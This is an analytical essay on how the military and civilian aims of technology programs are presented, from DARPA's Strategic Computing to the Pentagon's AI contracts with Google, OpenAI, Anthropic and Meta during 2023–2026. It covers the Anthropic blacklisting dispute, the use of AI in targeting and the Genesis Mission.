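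Strategic Computing is therefore a better example of reverse justification in how its managers sold it than in who benefited. In *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic found few civilian products that had come out of the program. He noted that 90 percent of the parallel computers made by Thinking Machines, one of the companies DARPA supported most, went to federal agencies or defense contractors. Some of those agencies were civilian, so the figure does not measure military use, but it shows that the company, which filed for bankruptcy in 1994, had few commercial customers.

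ARPANET, the computer network ARPA began building in 1969, fits the pattern better. Its designers wanted researchers to share expensive computers, and they went ahead even though the armed services had not asked for a network. According to Roland and Shiman, ARPA justified such projects on national security grounds when Congress or the services insisted, but in practice cared little whether a technology was military or civilian. ARPANET later led to the Internet, which has brought far greater civilian benefits than Licklider needed to promise the Pentagon.

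### The Technology Reinvestment Project

In the 1990s the government tried stating both purposes openly. The Technology Reinvestment Project, launched in early 1993, paid for "dual-use" technologies, which could serve both the armed forces and commercial customers. *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996), a study commissioned by DARPA, reports that the project was meant to make weapons more affordable and help American industry compete. It also found that different groups defined "dual use" in whatever way supported their own positions.

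Companies had to apply in teams and cover at least half the cost themselves. One team worked on a hybrid engine that would make tanks harder to detect with infrared sensors and make city buses cleaner. Another developed a computer simulator for military surgeons to practice on, with possible uses in civilian medical training. On average, other sources contributed $1.33 for every dollar from the project, which suggests that many of the companies expected to sell something.

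President Clinton promoted the project as a way to help defense companies and workers after the Cold War, and called it "Operation Restore Jobs". The officials who ran it never thought of it as a jobs program, as Jay Stowsky of the University of California explains in "The Dual-Use Dilemma" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1997). The project could not quickly replace lost defense jobs, so the labor and peace groups that had supported it lost interest.

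Stowsky argues that Pentagon funding also pulled the project toward military needs. The project's managers had to show the Pentagon that industry would not have done the work without a grant. The easiest way was to choose features that only the armed forces wanted, since companies would already be developing anything with a large commercial market. But the more such features a product had, the harder it was to sell to anyone else.

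The government wanted an American flat-panel display industry that could compete with Japan's, and ran some of the development work through the project. The military displays had to work in Arctic cold and desert heat, and came in nonstandard sizes. Ordinary computer makers needed none of this, so the United States risked subsidizing an industry whose only customer would be the Pentagon.

After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, military representatives had to make up a majority of each panel that selected projects, and Congress required a report on the military objective of every new project before any money was spent. After the 1996 fiscal year, the Pentagon replaced the program with one aimed more clearly at defense.

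The stated purpose of such programs often depends on whose support they need. Clinton spoke of jobs when he needed public support, and project managers stressed weapons when they needed money from a Congress that wanted weapons. Kahn's plan had changed similarly between 1982 and 1983. Funding requests are therefore better evidence of what sponsors wanted to hear than of what researchers hoped to do.

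Universities and companies still have reason to describe their work in military terms, and some critics now accuse AI companies of using national security to win commercial advantages. In November 2025 the Pentagon named six technologies it considered critical to American military superiority. The Association of American Universities responded with a series of articles on how university research contributed to them, including Pyati's *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*. The title makes defense sound like the aim of the research, though Newell and many of his colleagues felt free to follow their own interests.

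## Google's Project Maven and Project Nimbus contracts

In 1983 DARPA's managers emphasized weapons because Congress would fund them. By contrast, when Google began selling AI to the Pentagon in 2017 under Project Maven, some of its executives worried about how that would look. Journalists later obtained emails, risk assessments and contract documents from Maven and from Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with Israel, so Google's public statements can be compared with what its staff wrote to one another.

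### What Google built for Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program for analyzing drone video with AI. According to The Intercept (2019), Google's software labeled buildings and other objects in the footage to help Air Force analysts identify targets. An internal timeline quoted in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) lists the first tasks as "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking of certain classes of objects".

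In October 2017, a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would start testing the Project Maven software the following June. The engineers were also considering "more challenging use-cases" that the customer had raised. Google was therefore developing a product with a military user, a closer relationship than selling the Air Force an existing product.

After the contract became public in March 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that it was "only" for $9 million. The previous September, Aileen Black of the defense sales team had described a total deal of $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. That averages $10 million a year, so Greene may have been referring to a shorter period, but "only" was still misleading about what her sales staff expected. Black wrote that as the program grew, spending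 was "budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept read this as Google's future revenue, though it could also mean the Pentagon's spending on the whole program. Black also linked Maven to a much larger cloud contract, apparently one worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless".

### The emails about publicity

Google worked on Maven through another contractor, ECS Federal, under terms that barred press releases without both sides' consent. Black told colleagues that the Defense Department would not mention Google without the company's approval. But she expected the news to leak, partly because the public could request the contract records. She saw some advantage in announcing the deal early and asked, "Wouldn't it be best to have it released on our terms?"

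Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, was more worried. Business Insider quotes her advice to Scott Frohman, the head of defense sales: "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". She feared a media story that Google was "secretly building AI weapons", and wanted to protect the "very positive images" of its AI work, which she and Greene had been discussing under the name "Humanistic AI".

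The executives were discussing how to publicize a Pentagon contract, so following Li's advice would have hidden the technology but not the customer. Her advice is good evidence that a senior scientist knew how the work might look, but not that she thought Google was building weapons, since she was describing what the press might say. Google did not announce the contract, and The Intercept and Gizmodo broke the news.

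Maven is a case of later conversion, because Google had developed its AI mainly for consumers and businesses before adapting it for the Air Force. The sale was kept quiet, but nobody in the published emails proposed presenting Maven as a civilian project, so there was no civilian cover story.

### The protest and the 2018 principles

By early April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter against the Project Maven contract, according to Android Authority. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* gives a later total of more than 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June, Google said it would let the contract expire in March 2019.

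Six days later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". But Pichai wrote in the same post that Google would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue.

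Google's pledge was much narrower than a ban on military work. A general-purpose tool does not have injury as its principal purpose, even if an army uses it to help choose targets. Google promised to consider, among other factors, whether it was "providing general-purpose tools" or "developing custom solutions". It is debatable whether the pledge would have ruled out Maven itself, whose software labeled objects for analysts.

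In an email in early 2019, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that another company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computers, without Google's AI services. Google had stopped developing custom software for Maven but still allowed its computers to support the project. Maven later grew into a system run by Palantir.

### What Google said about Nimbus and what it signed

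In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI tools. In a statement carried by Deccan Herald, Google said the contract covers workloads (the data and programs customers run on a cloud service) from government ministries and is "not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads" connected with weapons or spying. When Bloomberg asked Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, about Nimbus, he described it as a request for proposals from Israel's Ministry of Finance, KQED reports. But that ministry had announced in 2021 that the project would also serve the country's "defense establishment".

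The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) drew on Israeli contract documents and an email from a Google lawyer. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) added two internal reports, one written in January 2021, before Google won the contract, and the other afterward.

| Subject | Google's public account | Contract documents and internal reports |
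|---|---|---|
| Customers | Israeli government ministries | These included the Defense Ministry and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, for unclassified work |
| Rules | Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy | "Adjusted" terms of service were the only ones that applied |
| Permitted uses | The standard terms ban uses that can cause death or injury | The government "may make any use of any service" in the supplier's catalog |
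| Oversight | Walker told employees that the company took the matter seriously | Google would have "very limited visibility" and could not restrict what agencies moved to the cloud |

Google's statement about workloads is consistent with much of this. The phrase "not directed at" describes a contract's main purpose and doesn't limit what the customer may do. Unclassified work for the Defense Ministry doesn't have to involve weapons. According to the internal reports, classified workloads fall under a separate contract, code-named Natrolite. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its role in that contract.

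The statement about rules is harder to defend. In October 2024 an employee asked Walker how Google was keeping Nimbus consistent with its AI principles, and he answered that everything on Google's public cloud was subject to the company's policies. The Israeli government had agreed to the acceptable use policy, but according to the second report, any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the way "most advantageous to the customer". The adjusted terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far they differ from the usual ones. A spokesperson, asked about the discrepancy, told The Intercept that Google had been "very clear" about the contract and its terms and that "nothing has changed."

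Some of the secrecy around the Nimbus contract served to protect Israel's data from foreign governments rather than to hide a military purpose. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* relays a report in The Guardian that the two companies had agreed to alert Israel through coded payments when they handed its data to another country.

### What the Nimbus documents leave open

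Before Google signed the Nimbus contract, its staff warned in a report that Israel could use the company's cloud services for "the facilitation of human rights violations". Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google had hired to examine the deal, recommended withholding machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. Google also estimated that the data center it would build for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to civilian customers such as banks and the drug maker Teva.

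Evidence of actual military use comes from documents later than the risk assessment, which listed only what might go wrong. TIME saw one showing that the Defense Ministry had its own secure entry point to Google Cloud, and a draft contract from March 2024 for consulting to give more of the ministry's units access to automation tools. Ynet's *This is how Google changed the battlefield in Gaza* reports that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Google employees worked to give the defense establishment access to Vertex, a platform for building and running AI models. The ministry pressed for quick access and warned that it might otherwise have to turn to Amazon.

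These documents show that Google helped a military customer during a war, which makes its description of Nimbus look increasingly selective. They do not show that the Israeli military used Google's AI to choose a target. Fortune (2025) reported that an Israeli colonel credited AI with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza while the Google Cloud logo appeared on a screen behind her, but Microsoft's and Amazon's logos were there too. The digital rights group EFF accepts that conclusive public evidence of violations has not emerged for every company involved, but calls waiting for such proof "willful blindness". Google's own lack of such evidence means little, because the contract let it see so little of what its customer was doing.

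The Israeli government openly stated that Nimbus had both civilian and military purposes. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reports that the government also required weapons companies to buy the services. Google's account is closer to what one would expect of a dual-use program, because it emphasized the real civilian services and played down the military ones.

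### The 2025 revision

In February 2025 Google replaced its AI principles with a shorter set that omitted the pledge against weapons and surveillance. *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the change, said that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people and that governments and international bodies had published their own standards. It also cited a "global competition" for leadership in AI, in which Google thought democracies should lead and work with companies to support national security. The company still promised to assess whether the benefits of its work substantially outweighed the risks, and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

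These are understandable reasons to work with a democratic government's armed forces, but much weaker reasons to drop a ban on weapons, which Google could have kept while doing other defense work. The post does not mention the ban, so readers had to compare the old principles with the new ones to see that Google had removed it.

Google may also have wanted more defense contracts, though proving that would take internal records like the Maven emails. It was already doing military business before the revision. In 2022 the Pentagon chose it as one of four companies for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. But some of the work that followed the revision would have been awkward to reconcile with the old pledge.

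### Google's military work in 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Google and three other AI developers, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO (2025)). The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on contract records obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries used AI and to run seminars on using AI responsibly. Google had said publicly that its tools would help the department "address defense challenges", which was vague but did not hide the customer or the purpose.

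That September the Defense Logistics Agency signed a $48 million contract for Google's cloud services, according to The American Conservative. In December Google agreed to put a government version of its AI model, Gemini, on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform (Built In, *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*). The platform had 1.5 million daily users by June, according to Constantin (2026) in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

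The most contested agreement came in April 2026, when Google let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Google confirmed the deal, and people with knowledge of it said it covered "any lawful governmental purpose", according to GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that, under the terms, Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts said this wording did not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, also concluded that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use the government wanted.

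The classified contract had not been released by September 2026. A Google researcher who opposed it told Nolan that current models were too slow and large to run inside something like a drone, and that he was more worried about the precedent for later systems.

Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the total later reached about a thousand. This time Google did not give way, and management told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said layoffs had weakened the workforce and Google had shut down many internal mailing lists used for organizing. Most of Google's competitors had accepted similar terms, so refusing would also have set it apart. A director left over the contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Two more departures in October drew attention to the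 company's oversight of military work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*.

Since 2025 Google's military work has been declared dual use, though the company still discloses little about the terms.

### Concealment or a controversial sale?

The published documents are much more consistent with Google managing a controversial sale than with it hiding a military purpose. The sales staff wrote about revenue and competing with Amazon, while Li wanted to protect the reputation of Google's other AI work. Nothing in the documents suggests that Google developed its AI to strengthen an army and used medicine or science to disguise this. Google also became more open as controversy did it less harm. It kept a $15 million contract quiet in 2017, but by 2026 it was telling its staff it was proud to work with the military, which a company trying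 to hide a military purpose would have had little reason to do.

For some employees, the effect was still much like concealment. People who would not knowingly have worked for the military improved general-purpose models that it now uses. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said many colleagues did not know about the classified deal because Google had never clearly told them. He said the staff memo on military partnerships did not explicitly acknowledge the deal either. He added, "There was a pride in doing AI for good for a very long time."

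## American AI developers and the US military, 2023–2026

Google's rivals OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also moved toward military customers. In 2023 their usage rules excluded some or all military work, but by the end of 2025 all three were supplying the US armed forces, directly or through contractors. Early in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over two uses that Anthropic would not allow. The lawsuits that followed revealed much about how a commercial AI model had entered military systems.

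### What the developers said AI was for

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory aiming to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". In its 2018 charter, it promised to avoid uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI with several colleagues, founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned sale of shares, describes that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

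Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had no comparable founding mission for AI. It let people download its Llama models for free, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep a few companies from holding all the power.

None of these missions mentions or excludes defense. Someone who believes that American military strength is good for humanity could sign a Pentagon contract without feeling conflicted. The usage policies are more informative because they named specific uses, and the companies had to change them or make exceptions before taking on military customers.

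### From bans to partnerships

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Dropped its general ban on military use but kept a ban on weapons |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Let selected agencies use its Claude models to analyze foreign intelligence |
| November 2024 | Meta | Opened Llama to US defense agencies and their contractors |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Agreed with Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude on a network for secret data |
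| December 2024 | OpenAI | Joined the weapons maker Anduril to work on defenses against drones |
| May 2025 | Meta | Joined Anduril to develop headsets for soldiers |
| June and July 2025 | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Signed Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each |

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company removed the second phrase in a revision that it said made the policy clearer, and The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI then said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA to secure open-source software. That explanation is plausible, since the old wording could have excluded even a military hospital, but OpenAI could have written exceptions for such cases instead of removing the whole ban on military use.

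When Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage restrictions in June 2024, it said that its bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations still applied. The exceptions had grown by January 2026, when the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

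Llama's license prohibited military use until Meta made its exception. Meta gave modest examples of the new uses, such as Oracle using Llama to help technicians search aircraft maintenance documents. Meta had little power to enforce the ban because anyone could download the models. Three days before the exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one.

Much of the technology reached the armed forces through other companies. OpenAI said its work with Anduril complied with its policy because it aimed to protect people from drones. A developer that works through a contractor can truthfully say it does not make weapons, while the contractor builds its model into a system that helps soldiers find or destroy targets.

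### The Pentagon agreements of 2025

On 16 June 2025, the Pentagon announced an agreement for OpenAI to build prototypes for national security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's announcement described a pilot project to improve the Pentagon's administration, and mentioned health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defense. Both descriptions may be accurate, but OpenAI chose to describe the parts that sounded least military.

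Anthropic was more direct, putting "defense operations" in the title of its July announcement. In June 2025 the Army commissioned Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, and OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit for technology executives.

### How large is the military share?

Anthropic's two-year agreement could bring in at most about $100 million a year. That was about 2 percent of the company's annualized revenue in August 2025, which it said was more than $5 billion, and 0.7 percent in February 2026, when it said the figure was $14 billion. OpenAI's contract was for about a year, and its maximum was also about 2 percent of the company's annualized revenue, which was about $10 billion at signing. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million of OpenAI's $200 million at the outset, so actual payments may have been much smaller.

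These percentages don't include sales through contractors. After the Pentagon blacklisted it, Anthropic told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That estimate is a poor measure of military sales because the blacklisting also threatened contracts with commercial customers who worked for the Pentagon. Business customers provide 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and more than 1,000 of them pay over $1 million a year, according to PitchBook (2026).

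Meta earns about 98 percent of its revenue from advertising and does not charge for Llama. Palantir, by contrast, earned about 55 percent of its 2024 revenue from government customers. Judged by their sources of revenue, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are civilian companies with some military business.

Studies of what people do with the models also find mostly civilian uses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80 percent of conversations, and that more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work. Anthropic's researchers analyzed about four million Claude conversations in early 2025 and found that software development and writing accounted for nearly half.

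Both studies covered consumer accounts, so they cannot show how much the military uses the models. Anthropic could not have measured that use because, as Lin found, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, the version of its model for national security users. Even a small share of use can matter a great deal, because helping to choose one target has far more serious consequences than drafting thousands of emails.

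### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic began talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. Anthropic also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". If so, a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans very well.

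The Pentagon's main objection was that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed at a December meeting that officials call the company when they needed an exception. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an attack. Democratic accountability is another argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits in its contract.

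On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said the department would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger.

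Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also matters for latent capacity, because if a government can lawfully force a company to supply its model, the company's intentions limit military use much less than its policies suggest. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court had to decide whether the law would have allowed it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic answered that it had "supported American warfighters since June 2024" and intended to continue, but would not change its position on the two uses.

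Hours after the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor on a bad day for his own company, so the remark is better evidence of his feelings than of what the safeguards could do.

Anthropic's refusal suggests that it cared about the limits, because keeping them risked much more than its Pentagon agreement. But the refusal does not show that Anthropic was reluctant to do military work. The limits may also have helped its reputation with customers and employees, though the company could hardly have expected that to make up for a ban on doing business with military contractors.

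### Two courts and the replacement of Claude

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. The two suits have had different results.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism of the government. Michael had written a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down Claude once it is running on military systems, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind.

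Other evidence suggested that officials did not see Anthropic as a potential saboteur. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding software flaws. Lin noted that the Pentagon was always free to choose another supplier, but she rejected the wider punishment. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

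The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend Claude's exclusion under a 2018 law on government purchasing, partly because it did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. On 25 September a panel voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion. The majority found that the department "had ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its information systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judges have traditionally deferred to the executive on such questions.

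On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon meanwhile replaced Claude. By June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, Fortune (2026) reported, and it was testing products from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)). In early October the BBC learned that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether, in a story published in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Replacing Claude took longer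 than planned because it was part of so many systems, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

One developer's refusal therefore delayed the Pentagon and created extra work for it, but the Pentagon could still get the technology. Several companies had built similar general-purpose models for civilian customers, and the other companies were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

The dispute also affected Anthropic's business outside the Pentagon. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that it might lose material revenue because of the government's actions (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). It also described export restrictions that the Commerce Department imposed on two of its models in June. Anthropic had to disable both for every customer until the government lifted the restrictions.

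### Claude's role in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. Because of the phase-out period, Claude could remain in the military's systems when the war began.

One of those systems was Maven, now a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data. Both the BBC and the Korean account say Claude was used there to sort and analyze intelligence. The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war and says that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).

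It is less clear how closely Claude was involved in choosing targets. The Washington Post reported in March, citing people familiar with the system, that Maven and Claude together had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven contains other software, including programs that recognize objects in images, so Claude may have ranked targets itself, or it may have summarized documents about targets that other programs or analysts had found.

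Newsweek (November 2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The rate alone does not show that human review was superficial, because many people can review targets at the same time and planners may have prepared some of them long before the war. But at that rate, it is important to know how long each reviewer had and what information they could check without the software.

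The worst known error was a strike on a school in Minab that killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attributed the error to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

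Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models, so it is believable that he did not know, but this is not evidence that Claude was uninvolved. Maven's logs could show what role Claude played if they recorded what it produced and who acted on it.

Nothing journalists have reported about the war would clearly have broken Anthropic's rules. The company prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but a system in which an officer approves each target falls outside that category, even if AI finds and ranks the targets. Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned how the military used Claude during an earlier operation. His evidence was a remark an unnamed executive made to a software supplier, and Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic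 had no objection.

### The Genesis Mission

AI developers also work with the Energy Department, whose 17 national laboratories do both civilian science and nuclear weapons work. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The order's stated aims included faster scientific discovery, stronger national security and "energy dominance".

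The department is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a shared system called the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers can use the data to train models for particular fields, such as chemistry or plasma physics. AI agents can then propose experiments, run simulations and, in some laboratories, direct robots to carry out the experiments. The results go back into the models. The order called for a list of at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as biotechnology, fusion energy, critical materials and semiconductors, and a working demonstration on at least one of them within 270 days.

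In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon soon affected this work. After Trump's February 2026 order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

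The Department of Energy has declared the Genesis Mission dual use. It says it wants AI to help keep the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable and to speed up the development of materials for defense. Three of its laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons. Since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, the laboratories have relied on computer simulations and laboratory experiments to judge whether old warheads would still work. A model that predicts how matter behaves at extreme pressure could help both weapons scientists and researchers trying to generate electricity from fusion.

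The Genesis Mission order does not divide the money between civilian and military work. About half of the Energy Department's budget goes to the nuclear security agency, and much less to its Office of Science, but those shares predate the mission and are a poor guide to its spending. Better evidence would be how the department divides computing time between open and classified projects, and how many of the new models and datasets it releases to scientists outside the weapons laboratories. The mission's prominent promises about energy and medicine could prove unrepresentative of its spending, as the military showcase projects of Strategic Computing were.

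### Which military uses the public accepts

People distinguish between military uses of AI, though less sharply than the debate over autonomous weapons might suggest. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. The six uses they asked about differed in whether the AI was involved in lethal force and in whether it advised a human, needed a human's approval or acted on its own.

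Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as the AI became more independent. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries. Anthropic's refusal to support autonomous weapons is therefore close to a widely shared view, but there is little sign in the survey that people would object to Claude analyzing intelligence.

The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI is beneficial in general. People who favored a tough foreign policy were also more supportive, but the association was weaker. Jungherr and his colleagues suggest that people may judge military AI partly by their everyday experience of civilian AI.

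If they are right, advertising the civilian benefits of AI could increase support for its military use without anyone intending it. A survey taken at one time cannot establish this, because people who like new technology may approve of both civilian and military AI. The researchers also found, to their surprise, that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military uses. Some of these people may think their country needs military AI because other countries will have it. Ipsos conducted the survey in January 2026, before the war on Iran, so the answers do not reflect the strike on Minab.

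### Civilian products as military capacity

Observers have drawn very different conclusions from this record. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, makes one of the strongest criticisms. It argues that the debate about dangerous uses of AI has concentrated on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and has neglected how armed forces already use commercial models for intelligence, surveillance and target selection.

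Developers train general-purpose models on huge amounts of data, including personal information about ordinary people. A model that can find patterns in text and images can help a company analyze its customers, and it can also help an army find individuals. Khlaaf and her coauthors argue that because developers cannot reliably stop their models from contributing to such work, each civilian release also spreads military capability, including to adversaries. They add that a military system built on a commercial model inherits its weaknesses. For example, an attacker could plant misleading material in the public data from which the model learns.

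This argument holds even if no one lied. Civilian customers pay most of the cost of developing the models, and the armed forces can then adapt them for comparatively little. In the terms used earlier, this is later conversion on a very large scale. Thomas Christian Bächle and Jascha Bareis go further in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*. They argue that networked AI has an especially harmful potential because it has so many uses and can automate steps in the use of force.

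Maven is good evidence for the main claim about capacity. Claude, which Anthropic sold mostly to businesses, became so useful to the military that replacing it took months. The evidence is weaker that describing AI as benign made this possible. People would probably have bought AI for writing and programming however openly the companies discussed their Pentagon contracts, because the civilian benefits were real. The claim that AI is inherently violent is also hard to test, since the same reasoning would apply to almost any powerful general-purpose technology.

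Khlaaf and her coauthors suggest separating military AI from commercial models and from personal data. That would reduce some of the risks they describe, but the armed forces would have to pay for their own models. Supporters of the current arrangement would add that a rival that kept using commercial models might gain an advantage.

### The military purpose as an open aim

Amodei's essays support a different interpretation, that at least one developer has stated its military aims plainly. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In the same essay, he proposed that a group of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and then offer to share AI's benefits with countries that cooperated. Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir less than a month later.

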